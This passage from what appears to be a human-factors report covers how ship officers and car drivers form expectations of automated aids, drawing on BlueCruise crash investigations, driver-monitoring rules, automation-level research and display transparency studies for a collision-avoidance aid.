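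It does not measure calibration, the match between trust and the aid's actual reliability. Given ten correct proposals, an officer who accepts all advice and one who checks every proposal carefully will both accept all ten. They differ only when some of the advice is wrong, such as a turn towards a boat that the aid has failed to detect. The steady trust scores are also ambiguous. The assistant was equally reliable in both scenarios, so well-calibrated respondents would have trusted it equally in both, but so would respondents who ignored the difficulty.

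Respondents also tended to disagree that they had changed their plans after seeing the advice. Their own answers mostly matched the correct interpretation already, so they had little reason to change anything, and keeping their plans isn't strong evidence of healthy independence.

The written comments are more useful to a designer. One respondent feared that the officer of the watch "would stop thinking by himself", and another that junior officers would no longer learn to judge traffic. Others mentioned faulty sensors, jamming, spoofing and encounters in quick succession. Each of these can become an item in a scenario questionnaire.

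Seafarers in both Antwerp and Gothenburg saw over-reliance mainly as a danger for less experienced or less careful colleagues. The Antwerp trust scores did not differ significantly with sea experience, although some experience groups had fewer than ten people and a trust score does not measure what an officer would do on watch. Until somebody tests how officers respond to wrong advice, it would be unwise to assume that senior officers do not over-rely on these aids.

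### How names and earlier equipment create expectations

Operators have expectations before anyone trains them. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) describes a 2018 telephone survey of 2,005 American drivers about what they thought they could safely do while using five driving systems. All five required constant attention, but respondents heard only the systems' names, without brands or descriptions. Of those asked about "Autopilot", 48 per cent thought it safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33 per cent or less for each of the other four names, which included "Super Cruise" and "Traffic Jam Assist" (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems*, 2019).

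Another survey, *What's In A Name?* (2018) by the American motoring organisation AAA, found that 40 per cent of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist to be able to drive the car by themselves. Surveys like these measure what a name suggests to people who may never have used the system. Some respondents may also have recognised Autopilot as Tesla's system and answered from what they had read about it.

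Singer and Jenness tested 90 drivers on the road, all in the same Cadillac with its logos covered. Half had learned about a system called "AutonoDrive" from material that stressed its abilities and convenience, and the other half about "DriveAssist" from material that stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility. Both versions contained the same safety information, and neither contained anything false.

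The AutonoDrive group was significantly more confident in seven of the 18 driving situations and in all eight collision situations. They were also more willing to talk on the phone, eat, or drive faster than usual with the system on. During the drive, the system returned control without advance warning near the end of the mapped road. Drivers in the AutonoDrive group were more likely to take five seconds or longer to respond, according to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's fact sheet of the same title (2020). Many of the differences in belief remained after the drive, and some grew.

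Because the name and the emphasis changed together, this experiment can't show how much the name contributed. The practical lesson for a ship's aid is much the same either way, since the same department usually produces both the name and the sales brochure, and a maker can mislead officers with them even if every sentence is true.

Drivers who had a personal demonstration found it more useful than other drivers found a booklet or video, but they were also the least likely to respond promptly when the car returned control. A demonstration of the ship's aid on a clear day could have a similar effect unless it includes a failure.

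An officer at sea would not expect an autopilot to avoid a collision, because a ship's autopilot is a familiar device that holds a heading or follows a route without regard to traffic. The Chalmers navigators compared AIM with the trial manoeuvre, a familiar radar tool that predicts how a turn would affect the distance to every tracked vessel. Some called AIM an "advanced trial manoeuvre". The comparison is reasonable, but it could lead a navigator to expect AIM to include every vessel on the radar, when in these trials AIM received only AIS data.

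Experience corrects some of these beliefs. Singer and Jenness describe a 2013 simulator study by Beggiato and Krems, in which 51 people received accurate, incomplete or incorrect descriptions of adaptive cruise control. Their beliefs became more accurate over three drives. People who had read an overstated description lost trust as they drove and ended with the least trust of any group. In a later road study by the same researchers and two colleagues, however, 15 drivers tended to forget limits they had learned about in training if they did not encounter them on the road.

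Operators therefore learn less from experience about rarer limits. The aid on the cargo ship detects small boats at three miles in 95 of 100 clear-weather approaches. If the approaches are independent, an officer who meets 20 small boats in clear weather has a 36 per cent chance of never seeing a late detection. His experience would then give him good reason to believe that the aid always detects small boats at three miles.

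### Ford's research before BlueCruise

Companies look for these misunderstandings but rarely publish what they find. The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* (2026) described confidential documents from 2018 and 2019, when Ford was developing its hands-free driving system, BlueCruise. Ford had given them to the American road safety regulator, which was investigating BlueCruise after fatal crashes.

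In June 2018, Ford had more than 40 people drive a Cadillac with General Motors' Super Cruise near Grand Rapids, Michigan. If the system let the car drift out of its lane, the driver had to steer it back. One driver in four believed the car would steer itself back. Four in five missed the first warning to take the wheel, a flashing green light, although they noticed later warnings.

Ford tested its own system, which was still in development, in California in 2019. Sixty per cent of drivers wrongly believed that the car would return to its lane, and more than half did not press the correct cruise-control button. When Ford simulated an event that required the driver to take over, 10 per cent did not respond to the first prompts.

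Ford told the newspaper that it then improved the dashboard graphics and the wording of the alerts. It said new users learned quickly, and nearly all participants in its tests before launch understood the "critical components" after one drive. It also said that neither customer feedback nor its own research since launch had shown that drivers found the system confusing. It pointed to a camera that monitors the driver's eyes and to more than half a billion miles of use. Dnistran gives a later total in *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*. General Motors replied that the 2018 results did not reflect its current system or how familiar customers now are with hands-free driving.

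The early figures come from a competitor's older product and an unfinished one, so they are poor estimates of how many BlueCruise drivers misunderstand it today. Ford was right to run the tests and to change the design after them. But its reply leaves some doubt, because distance driven does not measure understanding, and Singer and Jenness found that drivers could know their role almost perfectly and still overestimate what the car could do. Ford could give a convincing answer by asking the same question about lane drift to drivers who had used the released system for several months, and publishing the result.

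### Comparing expectations with the capability statement

The designer can now compare the officers' beliefs with the makers' figures. The following table shows how 12 invented officers answered questions about the aid on the cargo ship. The responses in the last column come from four options: improving the aid, changing the interface, training the officers or restricting the aid's use.

| What officers expect | Officers | What the capability statement contains | Response |
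|---|---:|---|---|
| "An empty display means there are no small boats nearby." | 7 | Detection at 3 miles in clear weather and 1 mile in heavy rain, in 95 of 100 approaches. No warning of a miss. | **Interface:** display the current detection distance for small craft. **Train:** practise with boats that never appear. **Restrict:** enforce 8 knots in heavy rain. |
| "It will slow the ship if a turn isn't enough." | 5 | The aid never changes speed. | **Interface:** label the button "Accept turn, speed unchanged". |
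| "It allows for what the other ship will probably do." | 6 | The aid assumes steady course and speed. | **Interface:** draw predicted tracks as "if course held". **Train:** practise with vessels that turn late. |
| "It would warn me if our position were wrong." | 8 | Out of radar range of land, the aid cannot detect a false position. | **Improve:** add a position source that does not use satellites. **Interface:** until then, display "position not checked". |
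| "It is as good in busy traffic as in quiet traffic." | 4 | Correct proposals in 99% of simple encounters and 80% of complex ones. | **Restrict:** withhold proposals in the types of encounter with the most errors. **Improve:** correct the planner. |
| "It can't see anything without AIS." | 3 | The aid also uses radar and cameras. | **Interface:** mark which sensor found each vessel. |
| "It will propose a turn about 15 minutes ahead." | 9 | No figure. | **Makers:** measure the timing and add it to the statement. |

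The order of work should not depend only on how many officers make each mistake. Three officers underestimate the aid, and one of them might dismiss a real boat as a false echo because it has no AIS signal. Five expect the ship to slow down, which could cause a collision the first time one of them relies on it, but a new label on the button would be easy to add.

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Consumer Education and Training for Vehicle Automation* (2026) treats training as only one means of encouraging appropriate use, alongside interface design, though training is tempting because it doesn't require changing the product. In an experiment that IIHS reported in 2019, 80 volunteers watched videos filmed from the driver's position in a Mercedes and said whether its cruise control and lane centring were active. Half had first been given a short lesson on what the dashboard symbols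 meant. The lesson helped many of them notice when lane centring had stopped, but they often could not explain why. Most volunteers in both groups struggled to understand what was happening when a vehicle ahead was still too far away for the system to detect.

This last difficulty closely resembles the empty display on the cargo ship. Training the seven officers who misread it would help for a while, but most of their later experience would seem to confirm their original reading. Showing a detection distance on the screen would remind them on every watch, and the speed limit would protect even an officer who ignored it. The officers would still need the training, because neither measure would reveal a particular boat that the aid had missed.

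Improving the aid removes the cause of a mismatch, but the makers then have to test the new version and correct the statement. Restricting the aid works even if officers never learn about the limit, but they lose the help it would have given. They may also look for a way round the restriction if they find it unreasonable, as the ferry crews did with their equipment.

Nine officers expect a proposal 15 minutes ahead. In this case the statement is at fault, because it doesn't mention timing. A planner might meet that expectation for a large ship with AIS, but none could for a small boat, because at three miles the vessels are less than seven minutes apart. The makers will have to measure when proposals appear for each type of vessel before anyone can tell the officers how long to wait for one.

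## Dividing the work so that the operator can still step in

An officer can recover from a wrong belief about the aid only if his own work gives him a chance to notice the mistake. The officer of the cargo ship has that chance when he approves each turn, but he might not when he only watches the aid steer. The designer largely determines whether he gets that chance when dividing the work between the officer and the aid, before drawing any display.

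### How much to automate at each stage

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published a model that designers still use for this decision. It uses much the same four stages as the MASS Code, and the designer picks a level of automation for each stage separately. An aid can therefore detect vessels on its own but leave the steering entirely to the officer.

| Stage | Little automation | Much automation | A choice for the cargo ship |
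|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting | The screen shows raw radar echoes and camera images. | The aid removes echoes it classes as waves and shows only tracked vessels. | Much, but the officer can bring back the raw echoes with one button. |
| Assessing risk | The officer judges the danger from each vessel's course and speed. | The aid calculates every CPA and ranks the vessels by danger. | Much. |
| Planning | The officer tries out turns on the chart, and the aid shows the resulting distances. | The aid selects one turn. | In between: the aid proposes a turn, and the officer can change it. |
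| Acting | The officer steers. | The autopilot turns the ship without asking. | In between: the autopilot turns the ship once the officer accepts. |

Parasuraman and his colleagues advised designers to judge each choice first by its effects on the person, including workload, situation awareness and skill, and then by the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. Automating an early stage can still do harm. A filter that removes waves may also remove a wooden boat, which the officer then can't see or assess.

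### What happens when the automation stops

The best-known evidence on the downsides of automating more is a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which pooled the results of 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. More automation meant a higher level within a stage, automation of a later stage, or both. For each experiment, they ranked the versions from least to most automated and used Kendall's tau to calculate how closely the ranking matched people's results. Tau runs from −1 (more automation always goes with worse results) to 1 (always with better ones).

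The average was 0.51 for routine performance, so people and automation together usually did better with more automation. It was −0.34 for performance after the automation failed and people had to do the task by hand. For situation awareness it was −0.29, which only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). Workload tended to fall as automation increased, but less consistently.

The harm seemed most likely to appear when automation went beyond analysing information and began to select actions. *Automation in Human-Machine Networks* (2017) likewise concludes from these results that automation limited to gathering and analysing information typically improves routine work without making failures worse. The cargo ship's aid goes further by proposing turns as well as calculating the CPA. A designer who wanted to reduce the risk could replace the proposals with a better tool for the officer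 to try out turns.

The averages show the direction of the effect, but not how many seconds an officer would lose or how many more collisions would follow. Only about half of the experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and some of those found no loss. A complete breakdown is also easier to notice than a boat missing from a working display, so the results do not cover the cargo ship's most dangerous failure.

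Researchers still disagree about how far such results apply outside the laboratory. David Kaber, who had helped to run several of the pooled experiments, was concerned that the individual results were inconsistent. In a reply to him, Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that anyone could use such data to predict performance in a reasonably complex system. In their view, complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and have emergent behaviour that experiments on simple tasks can't reveal. They preferred to derive design principles from studies of complex work. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defended the model and argued that simplifying some parts and elaborating others would address some of Kaber's concerns. He had argued earlier that the trade-off might not be inevitable.

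A ship's bridge is closer to the complex settings Jamieson and Skraaning had in mind than to a laboratory task, so the meta-analysis is a weak basis for predicting how officers will perform. It is still a good reason to test them with the aid switched off, especially if a designer has automated the choice of action.

### Waiting for approval or acting unless vetoed

An aid that selects a turn can wait for the officer to approve it, or announce it and go ahead unless he objects. These are levels five and six on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale. If the officer is too busy with a radio call to respond, the ship stays on its course at level five but turns at level six.

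The capability statement lets us compare the two. In complex encounters, the aid's proposals are correct 80% of the time. Suppose the officer overlooks correct and wrong proposals equally often, and always decides correctly when he responds.

| Complex encounters in which the officer does not respond | Needs approval: correct turns not made | Allows a veto: wrong turns made |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 in 100 | 8 | 2 |
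| 40 in 100 | 32 | 8 |
| 50 in 100 | 40 | 10 |

If the officer is equally attentive under both arrangements, the veto produces fewer errors. But he may be less attentive under the veto, because the aid will turn the ship even if he doesn't look. If he overlooked 10 proposals in 100 when the aid needed his approval and 50 when it didn't, approval would produce eight errors and the veto ten. The two would produce the same number of errors if he overlooked 40 under the veto. In simple encounters, where the aid is correct 99 times in 100, the veto would produce only one wrong turn in 100 even if he never looked.

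After a missed proposal, there may still be time for a second alert, but a wrong turn changes the encounter for every ship nearby, and another officer may already have begun to respond to it. The time allowed for a veto also matters, because two ships closing at 27 knots get 0.45 nautical miles nearer to each other during a 60-second countdown.

*Task Partitioning Effects in Semi-Automated Human–Machine System Performance* (2014) offers some indirect evidence on attention. In a simulated combat task, a computer located and identified targets while the pilot decided whether to release a weapon. Pilots responded faster to a monitoring task when they worked this way than under full automation. The result supports requiring approval only in a general way, because the comparison was with full automation rather than a veto, and releasing a weapon is a more memorable decision than one of many small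 turns during a watch.

For the cargo ship, approval is the better choice in complex traffic, where one proposal in five is wrong. A veto is easier to defend in open water with a single other vessel. However, an officer who has approved a hundred good turns may approve the next one without looking. The designer could place the approval button beside a preview of the turn, so that the officer at least sees the other vessels' predicted tracks before accepting. Neither arrangement helps with a boat the aid has missed, because there is no proposal to approve or veto.

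### Teammate or tool

Some researchers think designers should divide the work as people on a team do. Gary Klein and four colleagues set out what this requires in a 2004 paper, "Ten Challenges for Making Automation a 'Team Player'". Teammates agree to pursue a shared goal, keep one another informed and give up some freedom of action to do so. Each must be able to predict what the others will do, and to redirect them when circumstances change. Klein and his colleagues called these requirements challenges because machines at the time met them poorly.

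The Halland scenario in the Chalmers trials shows why predictability matters. Most navigators apparently wanted to overtake one ship on its port side and rely on an approaching ship to leave room. A program built as a teammate would need a way to receive this plan. The officer might draw the intended track on the screen, and the program would then check it and warn if the approaching ship failed to turn. The program would also display its own next move early and hold back minor messages while the officer was busy.

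Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, thinks computers should be powerful tools that leave people in control, rather than teammates. In his 2022 book *Human-Centered AI*, he argues that computers are not people and can't take responsibility, and that designers who imitate human partners give up what computers do best. He also objects to scales on which more automation always means less human control. A digital camera, for example, sets focus and exposure automatically, while the photographer still chooses the picture.

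On the cargo ship, a tool in this sense would let the officer set the minimum CPA, compare several turns side by side, adjust one by dragging it and cancel it at any time. It would record what the officer and the software each did. It would have no human name or conversational manner, and a button would read "Turn 30° to starboard" rather than "I suggest we turn".

Much of the dispute disappears at this level of detail. A tool also has to be predictable and easy to redirect, and Shneiderman would hardly object to a screen that displays the software's next move. The remaining disagreement is about whether the software should infer what the officer wants and adjust its behaviour accordingly. This could save the officer work in a busy strait, but the software might guess wrong, and the officer would then have to keep track of its guesses as well as the traffic.

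The stronger case is for adopting the team's requirements without calling the aid a teammate. The master remains responsible whatever the software does, so the word misleadingly suggests that the aid can share the blame. It may also raise expectations. In Singer and Jenness's road experiment, a flattering name and description left drivers more confident in situations that the car couldn't handle, although the experiment did not test the word "teammate".

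### Two crashes with BlueCruise

The division of work in partially automated cars is one of the hardest for drivers. The car steers and controls its speed for long periods, and the driver has to notice the rare occasions when it fails. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents, described two such occasions in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026). Both cars were 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise in hands-free mode. Neither the cars nor their drivers braked or steered away before impact.

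On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mach-E travelling at 74.7 miles per hour (120 km/h) hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane of a motorway in San Antonio, Texas. The Honda's driver died. Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow down, above 65 miles per hour, for a vehicle that the sensors had never registered as moving. The owner's manual did not specifically mention this limit, so a driver could have read the whole manual and still expected the car to slow for the Honda.

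Ford told the NTSB that it had chosen the limit because of false alarms. At long distances, the sensors are more likely to mistake a sign or bridge for a stopped vehicle, and braking for no reason endangers the traffic behind. The car's separate emergency braking system was switched on, but Ford did not expect current systems of this kind to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake in these conditions.

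The driver was following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen. A camera on the steering column recorded where he looked during the last five seconds:

| Where he looked | Seconds |
|---|---:|
| Central screen | 1.4 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Central screen | 1.6 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Central screen | 1.0 |
| Road | 0.2 |

He looked at the road for one second in total, but the monitoring software classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. It gave an alert only after five continuous seconds of looking away, and looking forward for 0.2 seconds restarted the count. He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road.

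The second crash happened in Philadelphia at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024. A Mach-E travelling at 72.4 miles per hour (117 km/h) hit two stationary cars in a work zone with a 45 mph speed limit, killing both of their drivers, one of whom was standing outside his car while the other was getting out. The Mach-E's sensors first registered a stationary vehicle in its path 0.4 seconds before impact. The software requested a collision warning within the last 0.2 seconds, too late for anyone to react.

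This driver was impaired by alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and was probably using a phone. The camera software had classed her, with high confidence, as looking at the road throughout the last five seconds. A single image showed her holding a dark object near the top of the steering wheel. When investigators put another person in the same position in a similar car and asked him to look straight at a phone, the software consistently recorded that he was looking through the windscreen.

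In its findings, the NTSB attributed both crashes partly to the drivers' overreliance on the automation. It also criticised Ford's design. Ford allowed drivers to switch off emergency braking while using BlueCruise, to use hands-free mode in work zones with reduced limits, and to set the speed control up to 20 miles per hour above the limit. The agency made six new recommendations. Two were for Ford:

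- Change driver monitoring in new cars so that it adds up short distractions, distinguishes the road from a phone held in front of it, and times its alerts to keep eyes-off-road periods short.
- Make BlueCruise in new cars require active emergency braking, and tighten its speed control to limit excessive speeding.

In its other four recommendations, the NTSB asked the American transport department for design guidelines, and the road safety regulator for rules on driver monitoring, data recording and automatic crash reports to manufacturers. The NTSB can't order anyone to comply. Ford's explanation of the 65-mile-per-hour limit is reasonable as engineering, but the limit leaves the driver as the only protection at higher speeds. Ford had cited the eye-monitoring camera when it defended BlueCruise to *The Wall Street Journal*, but in both crashes the camera software classified a distracted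 driver as attentive.

Two crashes do not show how often BlueCruise prevents crashes, and an impaired driver speeding through a work zone might have crashed in any car. The NTSB cites a broader 2024 comparison by IIHS, which found that older Nissan and BMW models with partial automation did not crash less often than similar cars with only crash-avoidance features. This suggests that partial automation is mainly a convenience, though the comparison did not include BlueCruise.

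### Monitoring the operator's attention

The camera in the Mach-E tracked the driver's head and eyes, and software assigned each gaze to a zone such as the windscreen, the central screen or a side window. Only looking at the windscreen counted as attentive. After the driver had looked elsewhere for five seconds, the car gave a visual alert and a chime. If the driver was looking at the instruments, the chime sounded three seconds after the visual alert, and only if the driver had not responded. If the driver remained inattentive, the car gave a constant sound and a physical alert, and finally braked, either to about 6 miles per hour or to a stop.

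Such a sequence gives a mild warning to a driver who has only glanced away and reserves stronger measures for one who may have fallen asleep. In San Antonio, its weakness was in the first step. The driver received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before impact, and neither escalated. He must have silenced each alert by looking up, then looked back at the screen.

Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, has stricter requirements for its top ratings. The NTSB compared them with Ford's system:

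| | Ford's system in the two crashes | Euro NCAP requirements |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not added together | Detected at a total of 10 seconds within 30 |
| Look at the road that restarts the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Phone held at the top of the wheel | Could count as looking at the road | Software must detect phone use in specified positions |

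The European rule would have counted the San Antonio driver's short glances together, but it might not have produced another alert in time. If he looked at the road for two seconds between the last alert and the final five-second recording, the count would have started again.

UN Regulation No. 171, in force since September 2024, covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. It requires them to monitor the driver's engagement and escalate warnings if the driver does not respond. The United States does not apply UN vehicle regulations and had no performance standard for driver monitoring when the NTSB reported. The European Union has separately required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026.

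Even a stricter rule measures only where the operator is looking. In a 2018 study, "Automation Expectation Mismatch", Trent Victor and colleagues had people supervise a highly reliable automated Volvo on a test track for half an hour, until it failed to avoid a car or a rubbish bag in its path. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of the 76 still crashed into the object while looking at it. They had apparently expected the Volvo to avoid it.

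More recent work has not removed this doubt. Vasta and Biondi (2025) did a meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, because earlier studies disagreed about whether partial automation changes workload and glances away from the road. Those measures are useful, but a driver can do well on them and still misjudge what the car will do. The San Antonio data from the 2026 report are more direct evidence. Two alerts returned the driver's eyes to the road but did not keep his attention there, though data from one driver can't establish how often this happens.

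Monitoring is probably most useful when a second task distracts the driver. *Effects of Adaptive Cruise Control and Highly Automated Driving* (2014), a review of earlier experiments, found that drivers of automated cars who did something else had worse situation awareness than in manual driving. Software that detects a phone or repeated glances at a map can interrupt that task. It is much less likely to correct a driver who is watching the road and waiting for the car to brake. Better emergency braking may help that driver more. The NTSB calculated that braking 146 feet (45 metres) before the Honda would have cut the impact speed from 74 to about 39 miles per hour.

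A ship's bridge needs a different way to check attention, because an officer has good reasons to look at the radar, the chart, the engine display and out of every window. Ships already carry a watch alarm that the officer must reset every 3 to 12 minutes, but it checks only that someone is present and awake. At a closing speed of 27 knots, two vessels get 5.4 nautical miles closer in 12 minutes, so a small boat that the aid first detects at three miles could reach the ship before the alarm next sounds.

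The designer could instead check whether the officer has dealt with a particular vessel. When a new track appears with a small CPA, the aid might wait 30 seconds for him to select it, then repeat the alert more loudly, and finally call the master. This would show whether he is responding to the traffic rather than just present on the bridge. The check shouldn't apply to every distant ship, or officers will learn to select tracks without looking at them.

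### A remote watch without a lookout

When the display is empty, a remote operator can't look out of a window to check. On the evening of 10 August 2024, a 45-foot motorboat travelling at about 20 knots hit a small uncrewed research vessel that was holding its position on Lake Erie, off Monroe, Michigan. The research vessel, which belonged to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), was a total loss, and the motorboat's operator suffered a minor injury.

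The vessel was 15.7 feet (4.8 metres) long, with about a foot of its hull above the water. It was in a mode called "adapted hold", in which it automatically returned to set points if it drifted more than 150 feet away. According to Schuler (2026), in *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision*, the vessel could not assess nearby traffic or decide to avoid it. A pilot was monitoring it from shore. The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety* reported that he was working from home and that the vessel's navigation cameras were off.

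The vessel had automated the last of the model's four stages, moving back into position, but neither the automation nor the pilot was detecting or assessing traffic. Zhang and colleagues' "passive-control" operator stands by for a system that can signal when it needs help. This vessel couldn't do that when a boat approached because it had no means of recognising one.

The motorboat's operator had little chance to make up for this. He had six decades of boating experience, but the waves were three feet high, and the NTSB concluded that he could not easily have seen the vessel. His boat wasn't using AIS or radar, which the rules did not require for a boat of its size. Swanson (2026) reports in *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults 'Uncrewed Vessel' Watchstanding* that the radar mast was folded down. A designer of a remote vessel therefore can't assume that other boats will detect it and keep clear.

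In October 2026, the NTSB found that passive monitoring was not enough in an area with regular leisure traffic, and that the vessel had lacked a proper lookout. It recommended that NOAA match the monitoring of each vessel to its "actual level of autonomy", location and mode, according to Boating Industry's *NTSB Calls for Stronger Safety Standards for Uncrewed Surface Vessels* (2026). It also asked NOAA to make its vessels easier to detect and to test whether other boats can detect them. It called on the manufacturer, SeaTrac, to improve the vessel's visibility, and on the U.S. Coast Guard to write national standards and put them into regulations.

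The U.S. Coast Guard had been drafting policies on such vessels since 2020, and the NTSB noted in its report that two were still unpublished. In June 2026, however, the Coast Guard had issued an internal work instruction on overseeing uncrewed and remotely controlled operations.

"Monitored from shore" is too vague for a capability statement. A boat at 20 knots covers a nautical mile in three minutes, so a pilot who checks the cameras every ten minutes could miss its entire approach from more than three miles away. Even ten-minute checks are harder to keep up if the same pilot is responsible for three vessels. In waters like these, someone has to watch continuously, or the vessel needs sensors that can detect a boat and alert the pilot early enough to act. The pilot also needs a way to warn the boat, and the Lake Erie vessel had no audible means of doing so. Before allowing a hold mode, the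 designer should state who or what detects traffic while it is active, and how quickly the pilot can move the vessel or warn an approaching boat.

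## Showing what the aid sees, intends and does not know

An officer who has to approve a turn needs information to judge it. Transparency means displaying what the aid detects, what it concludes and what it plans to do. An explanation adds the reason the aid chose one manoeuvre over another. Both take up screen space and the officer's time, so a designer has to decide what to show and when.

### What navigators make of a bare route

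In *Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships*, Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset (2023) tested a display that showed little more than a proposed route. Seven final-year deck-officer students, each with at least two years at sea, played operators responsible for eight ships. When a ship raised an alert, the student went to its simulated bridge and had at least 60 seconds before the ship had to manoeuvre. A dotted red line on the electronic chart marked the proposed route. An experienced navigator had prepared the routes in advance, and four of the eight scenarios had a better solution than the one proposed.

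In one of those four, two ships were approaching from starboard. The route passed behind the first ship and then turned to port to leave more room for the second. It looked to the students like a turn to port ahead of both ships. A student who approved or rejected that route would have been judging a manoeuvre the system had not proposed.

The students rated their understanding of the system by marking a line from 0 to 100 per cent. The average was 59 per cent for its reasoning, but only 40 per cent for how it built its picture of the traffic. All seven wanted the display to show how the system built that picture. They also all asked for a way to run a manoeuvre forward and see the outcome, which the Chalmers navigators had valued in AIM. Four wanted to know which COLREGs the system had applied, and three wanted it to mark the vessels it had taken into account.

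Seven students are too few to give precise ratings, but their requests are specific enough to guide a design. They rated the system's trustworthiness at 58 per cent on average when half its routes were second-best, so designers can't count on officers to notice that a route is mediocre just by seeing it drawn on a chart.

### Layers of transparency

The thesis *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* describes how Koen van de Merwe and his colleagues observed and interviewed 11 navigators, then listed the information a person would need to supervise a collision-avoidance system. The list was too long for one screen. In *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (2023), van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues sorted it by the stages of acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting, and then worked backwards from the decision.

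| Layer, in the order of display | What the officer sees |
|---|---|
| Decision and planned action | Whether the ship will give way; its planned track for the next three six-minute steps; its current and next course and speed |
| Reasoning | The vessels that affect the manoeuvre, coloured by risk; the type of encounter; the directions in which the ship can turn; the factors behind its safe speed |
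| Perception | Every tracked vessel and its type; the status of each sensor |

They put the decision first because a supervisor probably wants to know whether the system can avoid the collision before asking how it reached its answer. Two navigators then checked the draft displays by describing aloud how they thought the system would resolve each encounter, rather than how they would resolve it themselves. This is a good way to test whether a display makes an aid predictable.

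Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) tested the layers on 34 navigators in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*. The navigators interpreted 16 traffic situations at two levels of complexity. Four versions of the display showed different combinations of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs.

More transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without increasing their mental workload. But navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and plans when the display included its reasoning. If understanding the reasoning took the officer of the cargo ship an extra 20 seconds, the two vessels would be 0.15 nautical miles closer by the time he understood the proposal. Complex traffic made awareness, workload and comprehension time worse at every level of transparency, except that transparency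 cancelled out its effect on the second part of situation awareness, understanding what is going on.

These results agree with the generally favourable trend that van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2024) found in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of 17 articles. But the navigators in the experiment had little to do except interpret the display. The team also designed the traffic situations so that only one other ship was in direct conflict, and left out bad weather and technical failures.

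A US Army experiment with busier people had the opposite result. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026), 24 Army aviators handled several tasks at once on a computer while software took over some of the work when it estimated that they were overloaded. The screen showed the automation's state and the reasons for its actions in some sessions and hid them in others. Showing this information increased workload (p = 0.002), and the aviators understood and anticipated the situation better without it (p = 0.005). Vogl and colleagues recommend hiding it by default and making it available on demand or in selected phases of a flight.

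The two experiments differ in too many ways to compare directly. The aviators read about changes in their own workload and tasks, while the navigators read about ships. Still, one likely reason the results conflict is that extra information distracts little when reading it is the whole job, but much more when there is other work to do. An officer of the watch may be in either position within the same hour. The planned track can stay on the chart throughout because he takes it in at a glance, but written reasoning should appear only when he asks for it.

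### Explaining one manoeuvre against another

People who ask why something happened often want to know why it happened instead of something else. An officer who expected a turn to port wants to know why the aid proposed a turn to starboard, and has less use for a complete account of its calculations. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, April 2026) describes a method for answering such questions with a contrastive explanation, which compares the proposed manoeuvre with one alternative.

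The method works with planners that score each candidate manoeuvre by adding up separate costs:

total cost = collision risk + rule compliance + course deviation + other costs

The planner that Jose and colleagues used scores each candidate manoeuvre on seven items, including changes of speed and departures from the previous decision. A higher score is worse on every item, and the planner proposes the candidate with the lowest total. Because the total is a simple sum, a program can compare the scores item by item to find where the proposed manoeuvre did better.

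The program first selects an alternative for comparison. It takes the candidates that share a feature an officer would recognise, such as a turn to port, a lower speed or a track closer to the original route, and picks the one with the best total score. The officer then sees, for example, the best available turn to port rather than an obviously bad one. The program also makes a second comparison, with staying on the planned route.

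It then subtracts each cost of the proposed manoeuvre from the same cost of the alternative and bases its explanation on the largest gain. The costs below are invented for the cargo ship's encounter, when the small vessel is three miles away.

| Cost | Proposed: 30° to starboard | Alternative: 15° to port | Gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Collision risk | 2 | 9 | **7** |
| Rule compliance | 0 | 5 | 5 |
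| Course deviation | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| Total | 6 | 17 | 11 |

Collision risk has the largest gain, but an officer would not know what "7" means, so the program translates each cost into a quantity navigators use. Collision risk becomes the closest point of approach (CPA), and rule compliance becomes the number of the COLREGs rule. If the small vessel holds its course and the ship turns instantly, the two turns give passing distances of about 0.9 and 0.4 nautical miles. A fixed text template then produces a message such as "Passes at 0.9 miles; a turn to port passes at 0.4".

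This explanation is short and accurate, but it leaves out an important reason. An officer who reads only about distance could conclude that a larger turn to port would work just as well. But the head-on rule requires the small vessel to turn to its own starboard, which would take it towards the ship's new track. The program omitted the rule because its gain was 5, compared with 7 for distance, and that difference depends on how a programmer weighted the costs. Doubling the weight of rule compliance would raise its gain to 10, and the explanation would then give the head-on rule instead of distance, even though the proposed turn was the same. A designer could avoid this by showing both reasons whenever their gains are close.

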